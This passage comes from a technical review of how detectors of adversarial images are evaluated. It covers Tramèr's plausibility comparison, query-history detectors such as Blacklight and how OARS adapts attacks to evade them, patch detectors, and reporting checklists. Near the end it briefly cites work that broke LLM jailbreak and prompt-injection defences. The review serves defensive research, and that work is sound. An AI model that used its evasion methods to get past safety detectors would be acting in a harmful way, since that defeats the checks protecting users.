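RobustBench has no ranking at 10/255, but its figures at 8/255 set an upper limit for the classifiers it lists, because an attacker with a budget of 10/255 can make every change that 8/255 allows. The implied 81% is at least seven points above the best known result at 8/255, and the gap at 10/255 is probably wider. Tramèr's baseline was a classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, whose best model without extra real photographs scores 64.58% at 8/255, nine points below the current leader. Adding those nine points to the 59%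 would give about 68%, which is 13 points below Lee's implied 81%.

This comparison should use the leaderboard's "best known" column, not its AutoAttack column. MeanSparse ranks first on AutoAttack accuracy, at 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust of the 98 classifiers in this ranking on that basis. But an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. All 98 classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy to compare against hasn't changed much recently.

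### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr made the same comparison for 14 published detectors and concluded that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The table shows seven of the 14, and these seven all appeared in earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
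|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| The Odds Are Odd | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

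"Far more robust" is fair for most of the 12 but not all. The gap is only two points for Turning a Weakness into a Strength and four for Grosse's detector. Progress since 2021 may also have closed some of the smaller gaps, such as the seven-point gap for Feinman's detector.

The largest gaps are for a detector that Raghuram and colleagues proposed in *A General Framework for Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2021). They tested it on CIFAR-10 against detector-aware attacks with an L2 budget of 4.0. They reported a false positive rate of at most 20%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a 5% error rate on clean images, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.0, half that budget.

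Their MNIST claim is even harder to believe. They reported missing at most 5% of attacks at an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 3 with a clean 8, which the detector would usually accept.

Most of the 14 evaluations used no detector-aware attacks at all, which Tramèr considers the main reason for the implausible results.

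*Learning to Verify* reports much more modest results from a direct attack on its own detector at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the classifier has an error rate of 7.02%, the detector flags 5.55% of clean images, and 57.23% of the adversarial examples get past it. These rates add up to 69.8%, which implies a classifier with robust accuracy of at least about 30% at 4/255. Researchers had reached 79% by 2021, so the claim is easy to believe.

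### What the comparison can't show

#### Claims about oblivious attacks

The proof assumes that the detector correctly handles every image within ε, which oblivious tests can't establish. If the detector accepts adversarial images that the tests didn't include, the search in step 2 can return a wrong label.

Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. This is reasonable when a paper claims that its detector is robust in general, but the comparison is irrelevant when a paper claims only to catch oblivious attacks, which ignore the detector. Lee and colleagues tested oblivious attacks, so their figures would imply the 81% if they held for all attacks. The 81% doesn't suggest they measured anything wrongly.

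#### Implausible claims and plausible ones

A detection claim that implies a more robust classifier than any known could still be true, since the detector's designers may have made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, partly because many of the detectors use simple statistical tests on a network's activations, and simple methods have a poor record in robust classification. He argues that designers who stand by such a claim should announce the breakthrough openly and expect scrutiny.

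Passing this comparison is not evidence that a detection claim is correct. The Odds Are Odd implied a classifier 13 points below the best known, but a detector-aware attack later cut its detection rate to zero. The comparison can rule out only claims that imply a classifier implausibly better than the best known.

#### Computing cost

Nobody knows how to do the search in step 2 reliably for a real network. The accepted images could be anywhere in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and gradient methods may miss them. A detector could therefore be as good as claimed even if it can't be turned into a usable classifier.

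The comparison is informative only if slow classifiers are also hard to make robust. Tramèr argues that they probably are, because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that, in one artificial task, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, existing methods already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so they fail on new images.

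Later progress complicates this argument. The leading classifier on RobustBench was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, and the leaderboard lists it as using no extra data. More computing can apparently substitute for some real data during training. Tramèr's construction, however, uses extra computing only when it labels an image, and the evidence for that approach is less encouraging. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues in which no defence that did extra computing on each input improved on fixed classifiers.

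Gluch and colleagues also prove that computation after the input arrives can, in principle, outperform every fixed model. The proof concerns a specially constructed task with many valid answers and relies on several cryptographic assumptions, so it provides little evidence about photographs.

Certified defences offer a partial check on the factor of two, because their robust accuracy is mathematically proven. Tramèr compares a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier has 33% and the detector 32%. The theorem would predict this close match if the amount of computation made little difference. He cautions that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because unlimited computation clearly does help with certification by making it possible to check every image within the budget.

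#### Other kinds of attack and detector

The proof adds two distances of ε/2 to get at most ε. This step fails for visible patches if patch size is measured by the number of adjacent pixels changed, since two small patches in opposite corners don't add up to one larger patch. The proof also assumes that the system's verdict depends only on the current image, so it doesn't directly cover detectors that use a whole batch or earlier queries.

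### Later refinements

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) turned the converse into a practical detector. They replaced the exhaustive search with PGD and rejected an image if PGD found a different label within 2/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarially trained classifiers had a robust accuracy of 44.8% without rejection and 63.4% with it. The size of the gain is uncertain because another comparison of attacks in the same paper gives only 45.8% for what appears to be the same defence and attack.

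Palumbo and colleagues then let the classifier train on the unlabelled test images, including the attacked ones, before it labelled them. Robust accuracy with rejection rose to 73.9%. They note that this is below a "theoretical upper bound" of 79% from Tramèr's work and take that as evidence that their evaluation is reliable.

But the 79% is only the best result at 4/255 in 2021, not a mathematical limit. Tramèr's proof also uses one fixed system to judge x, x̂ and x′, while this system changes with the images it receives, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

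The equivalence may also not hold outside classification. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), cited in a later revision of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), proves that for some generative tasks, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than correcting the model's output. In classification, two labels that disagree reveal an error, because correct labels for the same image must match. A detector can't rely on disagreement in the same way for generative tasks, where several different answers can be correct.

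## Evaluating detectors of repeated queries and visible patches

Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to detectors that use earlier queries or to visible patches. Detectors built for these cases also target different attackers than those in most of the tests so far. A query attacker can't see inside the classifier and has to learn from its outputs. A patch attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only in a small part of the image.

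### How query-history detectors work

An attacker who doesn't have the classifier's weights can still estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different copies of an image and comparing the outputs. This often takes hundreds or thousands of queries. A query-history detector stores a compact description of each query, called a fingerprint, and flags a new query that is too similar to earlier ones.

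Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed an early detector of repeated queries in 2019. It uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers and keeps a separate history for each account. If the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history is too small, the detector bans the account.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers can easily open new accounts, so their detector keeps one history for everyone. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

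1. Sort the pixel values into bands that are 50 brightness steps wide.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image and compute a hash of each window. A hash is a code that changes completely if anything in the window changes. It includes a secret random number, so outsiders can't compute it.
3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one earlier query.

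The bands hide most small changes. If an attacker changes four pixels from 100, 120, 140 and 160 to 103, 116, 143 and 158, every value stays in its band and the fingerprint does not change. A larger change to one value affects at most 20 of the image's 3,053 windows and on average replaces only 0.3 of the 50 hashes.

Two images close to the original can be further from each other than either is from the original. This counts against Li and colleagues' argument that an attacker can't keep all the queries dissimilar because the final image has to be close to the original. Suppose two queries each change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, up or down at random. Each is an L2 distance of 1.74 from the original, but they differ from each other by 16/255 in about half the values, so the distance between them is about 2.46.

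### Results against standard attacks

Li and colleagues ran five query attacks on four image datasets, with up to 100,000 queries per attack. Blacklight flagged at least one query in every attack. For four of the five attacks, the first detection took seven queries or fewer on average. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded. Blacklight's false positive rate on the test images was below 0.1%.

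Some of these attacks would have failed anyway. On MNIST, four of the five finished less than half the time within 100,000 queries, even with nothing blocking them. The CIFAR-10 results are more informative, because the median attack there needed only 760 to 6,447 queries without a defence. Li and colleagues also tested the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10:

| | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
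| Attack queries flagged | 1.0% to 1.8% | 68.8% to 99.6% |
| Average queries before the first flag | 52 to 54 | 2 to 28 |
| Attacks that succeed if the attacker persists | 78% to 100% | 0% |

The 2019 detector flags a low share of queries mostly because of its design. It needs about 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its history after each detection, so it can flag only about one query in 51, or 2%. If attackers had only one account each, a ban after 52 queries would stop most of these attacks.

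A more useful measure for this detector is the number of accounts an attack uses. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that six standard attacks succeeded against it 98% to 100% of the time, using an average of 2 to 21 accounts, or roughly one for every 50 queries.

Li and colleagues also tried changing the attacks to evade Blacklight, for instance by adding noise to each query or shifting the image. Blacklight flagged at least one query in every successful attack. But two of the five attacks succeeded in all 20 trials when they shifted the images, and the results don't show whether rejecting the flagged queries would have stopped them. Li and colleagues had criticised the 2019 detector for flagging attacks without stopping them.

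In another test, the attacker paused after each rejection until Blacklight next cleared its history. With daily clearing, the fastest attack would take about three years. That delay applies only if the attacker keeps sending queries similar enough to be rejected.

### Attacks adjusted to the detector

An attacker learns from every rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this information in OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling), a method for modifying existing query attacks. OARS adjusts an attack's settings until few of its queries are rejected, then replaces any query that is still rejected.

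They tested six attacks on 100 images each, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries. The table gives the success rates against Blacklight, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, replacing rejected queries | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
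| Square | 0% | 0% | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HSJA | 0% | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | 0% | 7% | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The standard attacks had to stop at the first rejection, which partly explains why they scored zero. The next column shows the results without that rule and with all settings unchanged. Removing the rule accounts for nearly all of SurFree's improvement, but the other five attacks succeed on CIFAR-10 mainly because the settings were adjusted.

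Blacklight still forces attackers to use more queries. NES takes about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,540 with Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost less than a dollar on a commercial service. Their averages leave out failed attacks, which can use far more queries. HSJA fails on half the ImageNet images, so if every failure used all 100,000 queries, it would need about 128,000 queries per success instead of 27,620.

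The perturbation budget is also fairly generous. NES and Square can change each value by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, compared with the usual 8. The other four attacks have an L2 budget of 0.05, adjusted for image size. If that means a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per value, the L2 distance on CIFAR-10 can be up to 2.8. The results don't show how often the attacks would succeed with less distortion.

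Making Blacklight stricter didn't solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues raised its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false positive rate, measured on about a million images, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%.

A query-history detector's false positive rate rises with the number of stored queries, because a new query can match any of them. Suppose a clean query has a two-in-a-billion chance of matching any one stored query. With 10,000 stored queries, the false positive rate is 0.002%. With a million it is 0.2%, and with ten million it is 2%. A test on a small dataset can therefore make the detector look much better than it would be on a busy service.

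### A detector claimed to force large distortion

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, proposed a detector that they describe as robust to OARS. (The Mahalanobis detector was the work of a different Lee.) It has two phases:

- Phase 1 looks for similar queries in much the same way as Blacklight, but with wider bands and some random rounding.
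- Phase 2 examines groups of at least 15 similar queries. It tests whether the classifier's probability for one label is correlated from one query to the next, as it tends to be when an attack builds on earlier answers.

Phase 2 is meant to prevent false alarms on similar but harmless images, such as frames from a fixed camera. The designers tested this on 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 queries per sequence. The table gives the number of sequences flagged in the CIFAR-10 test.

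| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 0 | 0 |

This is a much harder test for Blacklight than unrelated photographs, and the new detector does well on it. A larger test could include slow changes, such as a person gradually walking into view, which might also make the probabilities drift.

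The false positive rates from the designers' other main test are harder to interpret. That test shuffled the camera stills, which removes most of the correlation that phase 2 looks for. The paper also defines the true and false positive rates as the shares of flagged queries that do and don't belong to an attack. Those shares must add up to 1, but Blacklight's figures for one attack are 1.00 and 0.28, so the designers must have calculated something else.

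#### The test against OARS

The designers tested phase 1 alone against the OARS versions of HSJA and Boundary. They used 20 images from each dataset and allowed 50,000 queries per image.

| Dataset | Attack | Success against phase 1 | Success against Blacklight | Blacklight, as reported by Feng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HSJA | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| ImageNet | HSJA | 0% | 35% | 50% |
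| ImageNet | Boundary | 0% | 55% | 38% |

The CIFAR-10 results reveal almost nothing about the new detector, because the same attacks also failed against Blacklight. The lower query limit can't explain that failure, since Feng's successful attacks needed only about 1,600 and 3,300 queries on average. Perhaps the attacks had unsuitable settings or a smaller perturbation budget, which the paper doesn't state.

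The ImageNet results are better evidence. One attack beat Blacklight on 7 of the 20 images and the other on 11, but neither beat phase 1 on any. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so phase 1 is probably harder for these attacks to beat than Blacklight. However, with no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate of either attack against phase 1 could be as high as 17%.

The query limit also made it hard for an attack to succeed. Lee and colleagues report that, without any defence, Boundary needs about 30,000 to 35,000 queries and HSJA 20,000 to 24,000. A detector that only doubled the number of queries Boundary needs would therefore have reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

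#### What the test implies about distortion

The designers write in their discussion that OARS succeeds against their detector, but only with a substantial amount of noise. But their results table shows no successes, so they had no successful images whose distortion they could measure. They also argue that any attempt to evade phase 1 would need similarly excessive perturbations.

The paper did measure the noise that OARS added to its queries. On CIFAR-10, HSJA's noise ranged up to 13.7 in either direction, compared with 6.5 against Blacklight. The paper doesn't specify the unit, but if it is brightness steps, the larger figure is a root-mean-square change of 0.031 per value, which is less than the budget of 0.05 in Feng's tests. An attacker can also send noisy queries and still end up with a final image much closer to the original.

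The random rounding may also have affected how OARS was tuned. The designers observe that OARS chose a noise level too low to get past phase 1, because the detector had sometimes accepted similar queries by chance. A tester could repeat each measurement and choose a higher level. Without that check, the failure may show only that OARS was badly tuned.

Leaving out phase 2 didn't make the test easier for the detector. Phase 2 can only clear sequences that phase 1 has flagged, so an attacker who gets past either phase gets past the whole detector. But the test covered only two of Feng's six attacks and no attack designed to avoid the correlation that phase 2 looks for. It supports the claim that phase 1 stopped these two attacks on ImageNet at these settings, but not the claim about every detector-aware attack.

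### Detecting visible patches

A patch attack replaces part of an image with a pattern that can contain any pixel values. An attacker can print the pattern and attach it to a real object. The attacker is limited in the number, size and position of the patches.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, compared their own detector with two earlier defences, Jedi and Themis. Jedi looks for areas where pixel values are unusually varied, and Themis looks for dense groups of strong activations in the network's first layer. Both then cover the suspicious area, and the versions in this comparison flag the image if this changes the network's output.

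SpaNN looks for patches without covering any part of the image. It marks the strongest activations at 20 different cut-offs, measures how they cluster at each one, and passes the results to a small network trained on clean images and images with one patch. The table gives each detector's accuracy on ImageNet for patches that fooled the classifier. Half the images were clean, so guessing would give 50%.

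| Patches | SpaNN | Jedi | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 89.1% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 83.0% | 63.9% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 80.0% | 57.8% |

Themis assumes that an image has at most one patch, so if it covers one, the others may still work. But each extra patch seems to have been the same size as the first, so the total patch area would have grown with the number of patches.

A second experiment used photographs of people and YOLOv2, a network that locates objects. It held the total patch area constant at 20% of each person's bounding box. Here Themis did better with two patches (92.6%) than with one (87.9%). However, Byrd Victorica and colleagues made the two patches by shrinking and copying a single one, and an attacker could design two patches to work together.

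Differences in this second experiment can also rest on very few images. With one patch, SpaNN's accuracy was 90.2% and Themis's was 87.9%. The patch fooled YOLOv2 on only 23% of the 288 test photographs, and the accuracy figures fit a test on 66 attacked and 66 clean images. In that case, SpaNN would have classified 119 of the 132 images correctly, three more than Themis.

#### Patches designed to evade SpaNN

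For the detector-aware test, Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed patches to minimise

(1 − γ) · (loss for hiding people from YOLOv2) + γ · (SpaNN's score).

They tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95, with five patches for each. As γ rose, the patches' ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate did.

The same patches reduced the detection rates of Jedi and Themis well below those in their own detector-aware evaluations, even though nobody had designed the patches to evade either defence. This suggests that the original evaluations hadn't found the worst case. The comparison is indirect, because Byrd Victorica and colleagues had adapted both defences and give the new rates only in a graph.

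A lower detection rate may also mean that the patches stopped working. The adapted Jedi and Themis flag an image only if covering an area changes the output, so they usually ignore a patch that has no effect. Suppose one patch hides people in 80 of 100 photographs and the detector flags 72 of those. A weaker patch hides people in 20, and the detector flags 18. The detection rate over all 100 photographs falls from 72% to 18%, but the joint success rate (the share in which the patch hides people and isn't flagged) also falls, from 8% to 2%. Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted both working and failed patches, so we can't tell from their detection rates whether the patches evaded the detector or stopped working.

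The evidence that SpaNN itself is robust has another gap. SpaNN sorts activations into marked and unmarked and then groups them, and a tiny change to the patch usually doesn't change the result of either step. The gradient of its score is therefore zero almost everywhere unless the tester substitutes a smoother calculation, and the paper doesn't describe one. Without a useful gradient, raising γ would mainly reduce the weight on hiding people, which could explain why the patches got worse at hiding them.

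### What to measure

The two kinds of detector need different measurements:

| | Query-history detector | Patch detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's effort | Queries per success, including failed attacks and rejected queries | Number of patches and their total area |
| Distortion | Distance from the original to the final image, separate from the distance between queries | Size, position and visibility of the patches |
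| False alarms | Real traffic in its original order, with as full a history as in normal use | Ordinary scenes with signs, screens and patterned clothes |
| More resources | Success with 1, 10 and 100 accounts | Success with one, two and four patches, at the same total area |
| Outcome | Share of images attacked successfully while the detector rejects queries or bans accounts | Share of images in which a patch both works and passes the detector |

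For a query-history detector, the tester should first run each attack with no detector and set the query limit at several times the number of queries the attack needs. The tester should then run the attack against a detector it is known to beat, such as Blacklight. If the attack fails there, its settings need fixing before it can provide evidence about a new detector.

Patch tests need many more clean scenes than some current datasets contain. One dataset that Byrd Victorica and colleagues used has 584 attacked images and only 16 clean ones, so a single false alarm raises the false positive rate by more than six percentage points. The tester should also design new patches for each combination of patch number and layout, because copies of a single patch may be much weaker than patches designed to work together.

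## What a detector evaluation should report and how to judge one

Query-history and patch detectors need their own measurements, but most of the failures in the earlier sections could happen to any detector. The table pairs each of these failures with a test that would have exposed it and the number researchers should publish.

| Failure and example | Test that exposes it | Figure to publish |
|---|---|---|
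| Different settings for different attacks (AmI's β in the 2025 re-test) | Choose one setting on separate data, then run every attack | All detection rates and the false positive rate at that setting |
| Threshold set on the fitting images (Borji's per-class detector) | Run the detector on new clean images | Target and measured false positive rates, with the number of images behind each |
| High AUROC, poor detection in use (ODIN on house numbers) | Fix the threshold before scoring any attacks | Detection rate at 1% and 5% false positives, and expected false alarms per million inputs |
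| Dataset artefact (MNIST borders) | Use data made in a different way, and run a trivial detector on it | Separate results for each dataset, beside those of the trivial detector |
| Unfamiliar or stronger attack (Gong's and Metzen's detectors) | Use several kinds of attack that the training data left out, at several sizes | Detection rate for each attack and size |
| Oblivious attacks only (Honeypot, DLA) | Attack the classifier and detector together | Joint success rate at a stated budget and false positive rate |
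| Failed attacks counted as detections or misses (SpaNN's patches) | Check the label and the detector's verdict for every final image | Number of images attacked, misclassified, and both misclassified and accepted |
| Broken attack (SABRE, the dropout detector) | Plant adversarial examples, add steps, enlarge the budget | Scores on both planted tests, the random-search score, and success at each budget up to 100% |
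| Outdated baseline (DLA's figure in the RLT comparison) | Run the strongest known attack on the older detectors | Baseline results under that attack |
| Implausible claim (the Mahalanobis detector) | Convert the claim to robust accuracy at half the budget | Implied accuracy beside the best known |
| Results that others can't reproduce (AmI, SABRE) | Run the released code on a second machine | Fixed code version, trained models and saved adversarial images |

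An evaluation should report the number of calibration images, because a threshold set on too few is unreliable. Yun and colleagues tested a variant of their detector on 12 combinations of dataset and model. They used 100 clean images to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, and repeated this with 20 random samples. The false positive rate on new images averaged 6.13%, with a standard deviation of 2.63 percentage points.

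The joint success rate should count an image as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 57 of 100 images, and 40 images are in both sets. An attacker who can try both attacks succeeds on 57 + 57 − 40 = 74 images, so the joint success rate is 74%.

### Published guidance

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 re-test with five recommendations:

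- Use strong iterative attacks, not just FGSM or JSMA.
- Show that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it.
- Report the detection rate and false positive rate, including at least the detection rate at 1% false positives.
- Test on more than MNIST.
- Release the source code.

They remark that these may seem obvious, but that most of the papers they re-tested followed none of them.

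The dropout detector shows where this advice helps and where it falls short. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with a false positive rate below 1%. A tester who follows the first two recommendations will use attacks that it catches less often. But Carlini and Wagner's own first detector-aware attack on it was too weak, and a tester could not discover this by following any of the five recommendations.

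The much longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) fills this gap. Its items on severe flaws cover the threat model, detector-aware attacks, code and trained models, accuracy on clean images, and basic checks that the attack works. Further items cover problems that affect only some defences, such as randomness or steps without a useful gradient. One of these is to try any new attack on a deliberately broken model. Three years later, Zimmermann and colleagues turned a similar idea into the planted-example test.

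The next table compares the two sets of advice on the same failures. "Partly" means the advice might have exposed the failure, depending on how the tester applied it.

| Failure | 2017 recommendations | 2019 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Different settings for different attacks | No | Partly |
| Threshold set on the fitting images | No | No |
| High AUROC, poor detection in use | Yes | Partly |
| Dataset artefact | Yes | No |
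| Unfamiliar or stronger attack | Partly | Yes |
| Oblivious attacks only | Yes | Yes |
| Failed attacks counted as detections or misses | No | Partly |
| Broken attack | No | Yes |
| Outdated baseline | No | Yes |
| Implausible claim | No | Partly |
| Results that others can't reproduce | Partly | Yes |

The 2019 checklist is weaker in two places. It recommends a ROC curve for defences that reject inputs, but no particular false positive rate. It also suggests trying another domain, such as audio, but has no item on using a second image dataset, the test that exposed the MNIST artefact. Without that test, a detector-aware attack would still have beaten Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, but it might not have revealed that the detector was checking the image border.

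Neither document covers which clean images to use when setting the threshold. A researcher could therefore follow both and still make the mistake that gave Borji a false positive rate of 77%.

The checklist covers only the most implausible claims, such as accuracy above random guessing at an L∞ budget of 0.5. Tramèr's later comparison with robust classifiers catches much smaller exaggerations.

Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and a screenshot of the SABRE paper, and asked it for one concern about a particular paragraph or figure. GPT-4 identified two of the impossible results that the conference's reviewers had let through. This shows that finding these flaws took little expertise, but Carlini had told GPT-4 where to look, so we can't conclude that a language model could audit a whole paper.

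He also used the checklist to find a bad baseline. The SABRE paper reports that adversarial training, the standard way to train robust classifiers, has about 30% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. The correct figure is about 90%, so SABRE's apparent improvement came mostly from an error in the comparison.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against treating its checklist as a test to pass. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry's, don't satisfy them all.

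#### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent guidance concerns language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). It describes the evaluation of these defences as worse than that of image defences a decade earlier, and recommends testing with human attackers as well as algorithms. Such tests would have exposed the weaknesses of Honeypot and DLA, but they wouldn't reveal a threshold set on the wrong images, because that error affects clean inputs.

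*Auto-ART* (2026) introduces software that automates robustness tests. It lists gradient masking and the use of a single distance measure among the recurring flaws in evaluations. Automated checks for these flaws would help with cases like SABRE, but testing a detector still requires attacks designed for its own score.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recommends public leaderboards with shared attack code, which worked well for image classifiers. Those leaderboards excluded defences that were hard to evaluate, such as those with randomness or non-differentiable parts. The same rule would exclude many detectors, including the one based on dropout.

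The paper also notes that independent researchers had broken more than 50 published defences, but predicts fewer such re-tests for language models because they cost much more. Re-tests were already scarce in 2019, when *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* counted one for every ten papers proposing defences. In one large re-test, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them, which is a good reason to publish code and trained models.

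### Applying the table to a recent paper

*Learning to Verify*, by Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far, is a good paper to audit because it follows much of this advice. Its detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The researchers train it to give the correct label to images that fool the classifier and are also designed to fool the verifier. In use, the detector's score is

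A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the label that the classifier chose),

so it flags an image when the verifier gives little support to the classifier's answer.

During training, the attack also makes the image's activations resemble an "activation signature", a record of the activations that best separate clean images of a class from attacks targeting that class. The finished detector doesn't use the signatures.

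| Item | Shown | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Data splits | 20% of the training images for signatures, 50% for the verifier, 15% for choosing the best version and 15% for thresholds, with a separate test set | How the researchers chose the weights in the training loss |
| Threshold | Set on clean images, separately for each predicted label; measured false positive rates of 5.1% to 5.6% | False positive rate for each label |
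| Operating point | Detection rates at 1% and 5% false positives | Why some results don't add up (see below) |
| Datasets and classifiers | CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, with three training runs | Figures for a second classifier, which the paper only describes |
| Attacks | Four detector-aware attacks, three of them absent from training | Untargeted attacks, restarts, and the exact loss that the test attacks minimise |
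| Budgets | L∞ of 8/255 and L2 of 3.0 | Any other budget; figures for an additional L2 attack |
| Joint success | Share of successful attacks that the detector accepts; attack success of 96.4% to about 100% | The joint success rate itself |
| Attack checks | Every saved image has the target label and stays within the budget | Planted examples, more steps, larger budgets |
| Baselines | Four other detectors, each attacked directly | A classifier trained on adversarial examples |
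| Plausibility | Enough figures to calculate the implied robust accuracy | The calculation |
| Code | A link to the implementation | Whether it includes trained models and the saved images |

#### What the results show

On CIFAR-10, 57.2% of successful PGD examples get past the detector. Since the attack fools the classifier at least 96.4% of the time, the joint success rate is between 55% and 57%. The joint rate counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

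The L2 results are much worse. The Carlini-Wagner attack gets 95.6% of its examples past the detector on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. At a 5% false positive rate, the detection rates are only 2.7% and 2.4%, below the 5% expected from flagging images at random, even though the AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.715 suggest some ability to detect the attack.

On STL-10 the detector catches 62% of these examples, possibly because the same L2 budget is tighter on larger images. An L2 distance of 3.0 allows an average change of about 14 brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 5 on STL-10 if the researchers kept the original image size of 96 × 96 pixels. Plotting the detection rate at several budgets would show whether the detector is really better on STL-10.

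Three of the attacks give almost identical results on CIFAR-10, with 57.1% to 57.5% of examples getting through. One is PGD, one is a variant of PGD, and the third takes AutoAttack's images and improves them with PGD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take the similar results as a sign that the verifier has learned something common to different attacks, but the results may be similar because the attacks search in much the same way. The Carlini-Wagner attack differs more from these three, and its result is very different.

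All the attacks also aim at a target label chosen in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and keep any image that passes, as Carlini did with AmI. If the nine attempts were independent and each succeeded 57% of the time, at least one would succeed on more than 99.9% of images. The attempts won't be independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but it could still be far above 57%.

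#### The baselines

The verifier easily beats the four other detectors, which let through 97% to 100% of the PGD examples designed to evade them. None of the four was trained on detector-aware attacks. When the researchers removed that training from their own method on CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that got through rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The comparison therefore shows that detector-aware training helps, but it doesn't show that a separate verifier is a good design.

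An adversarially trained classifier of the same size would be a more useful baseline. The researchers could also report how often the verifier alone labels attacked images correctly.

They do report that more PGD examples get through on CIFAR-10 with the signatures (57.2%) than without them (51.1%). The signatures mainly improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

#### Unclear figures

The detection rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 is 38.8% at a 5% false positive rate, and 57.2% of examples get through. These figures should add up to 100% if they come from the same threshold, but they add up to 96%. The first may use a single threshold for all images, while the second uses a separate threshold for each label. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

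The separate thresholds may also be unreliable on STL-10. The dataset has 500 labelled training images per class, so 15% gives only about 75 images for setting each threshold. With so few images, the true false positive rate for one label could easily be anywhere from 1.5% to 11%, even though the average over all ten labels is close to 5%.

Two tables also disagree on the share of SVHN PGD examples that evade the detector. One gives 56.90% and the other 56.35%. Both captions mention three training runs, and the paper says each evaluation uses 1,000 successful examples, but three such runs can't average exactly 56.35%. The means and standard deviations in the two tables would be consistent if the second table left out one run. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result, but the caption needs correcting.

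The paper's results support its claim to beat the four other detectors under the L∞ attacks it tested. The missing attacks matter less than they would for a detector that seemed to stop everything, because the joint success rate is already above 50% and a stronger attack could only raise it.

### Claims limited to known attacks

Not every detector paper claims to stop an attacker who knows about the detector, and researchers disagree about whether a narrower claim is worth making.

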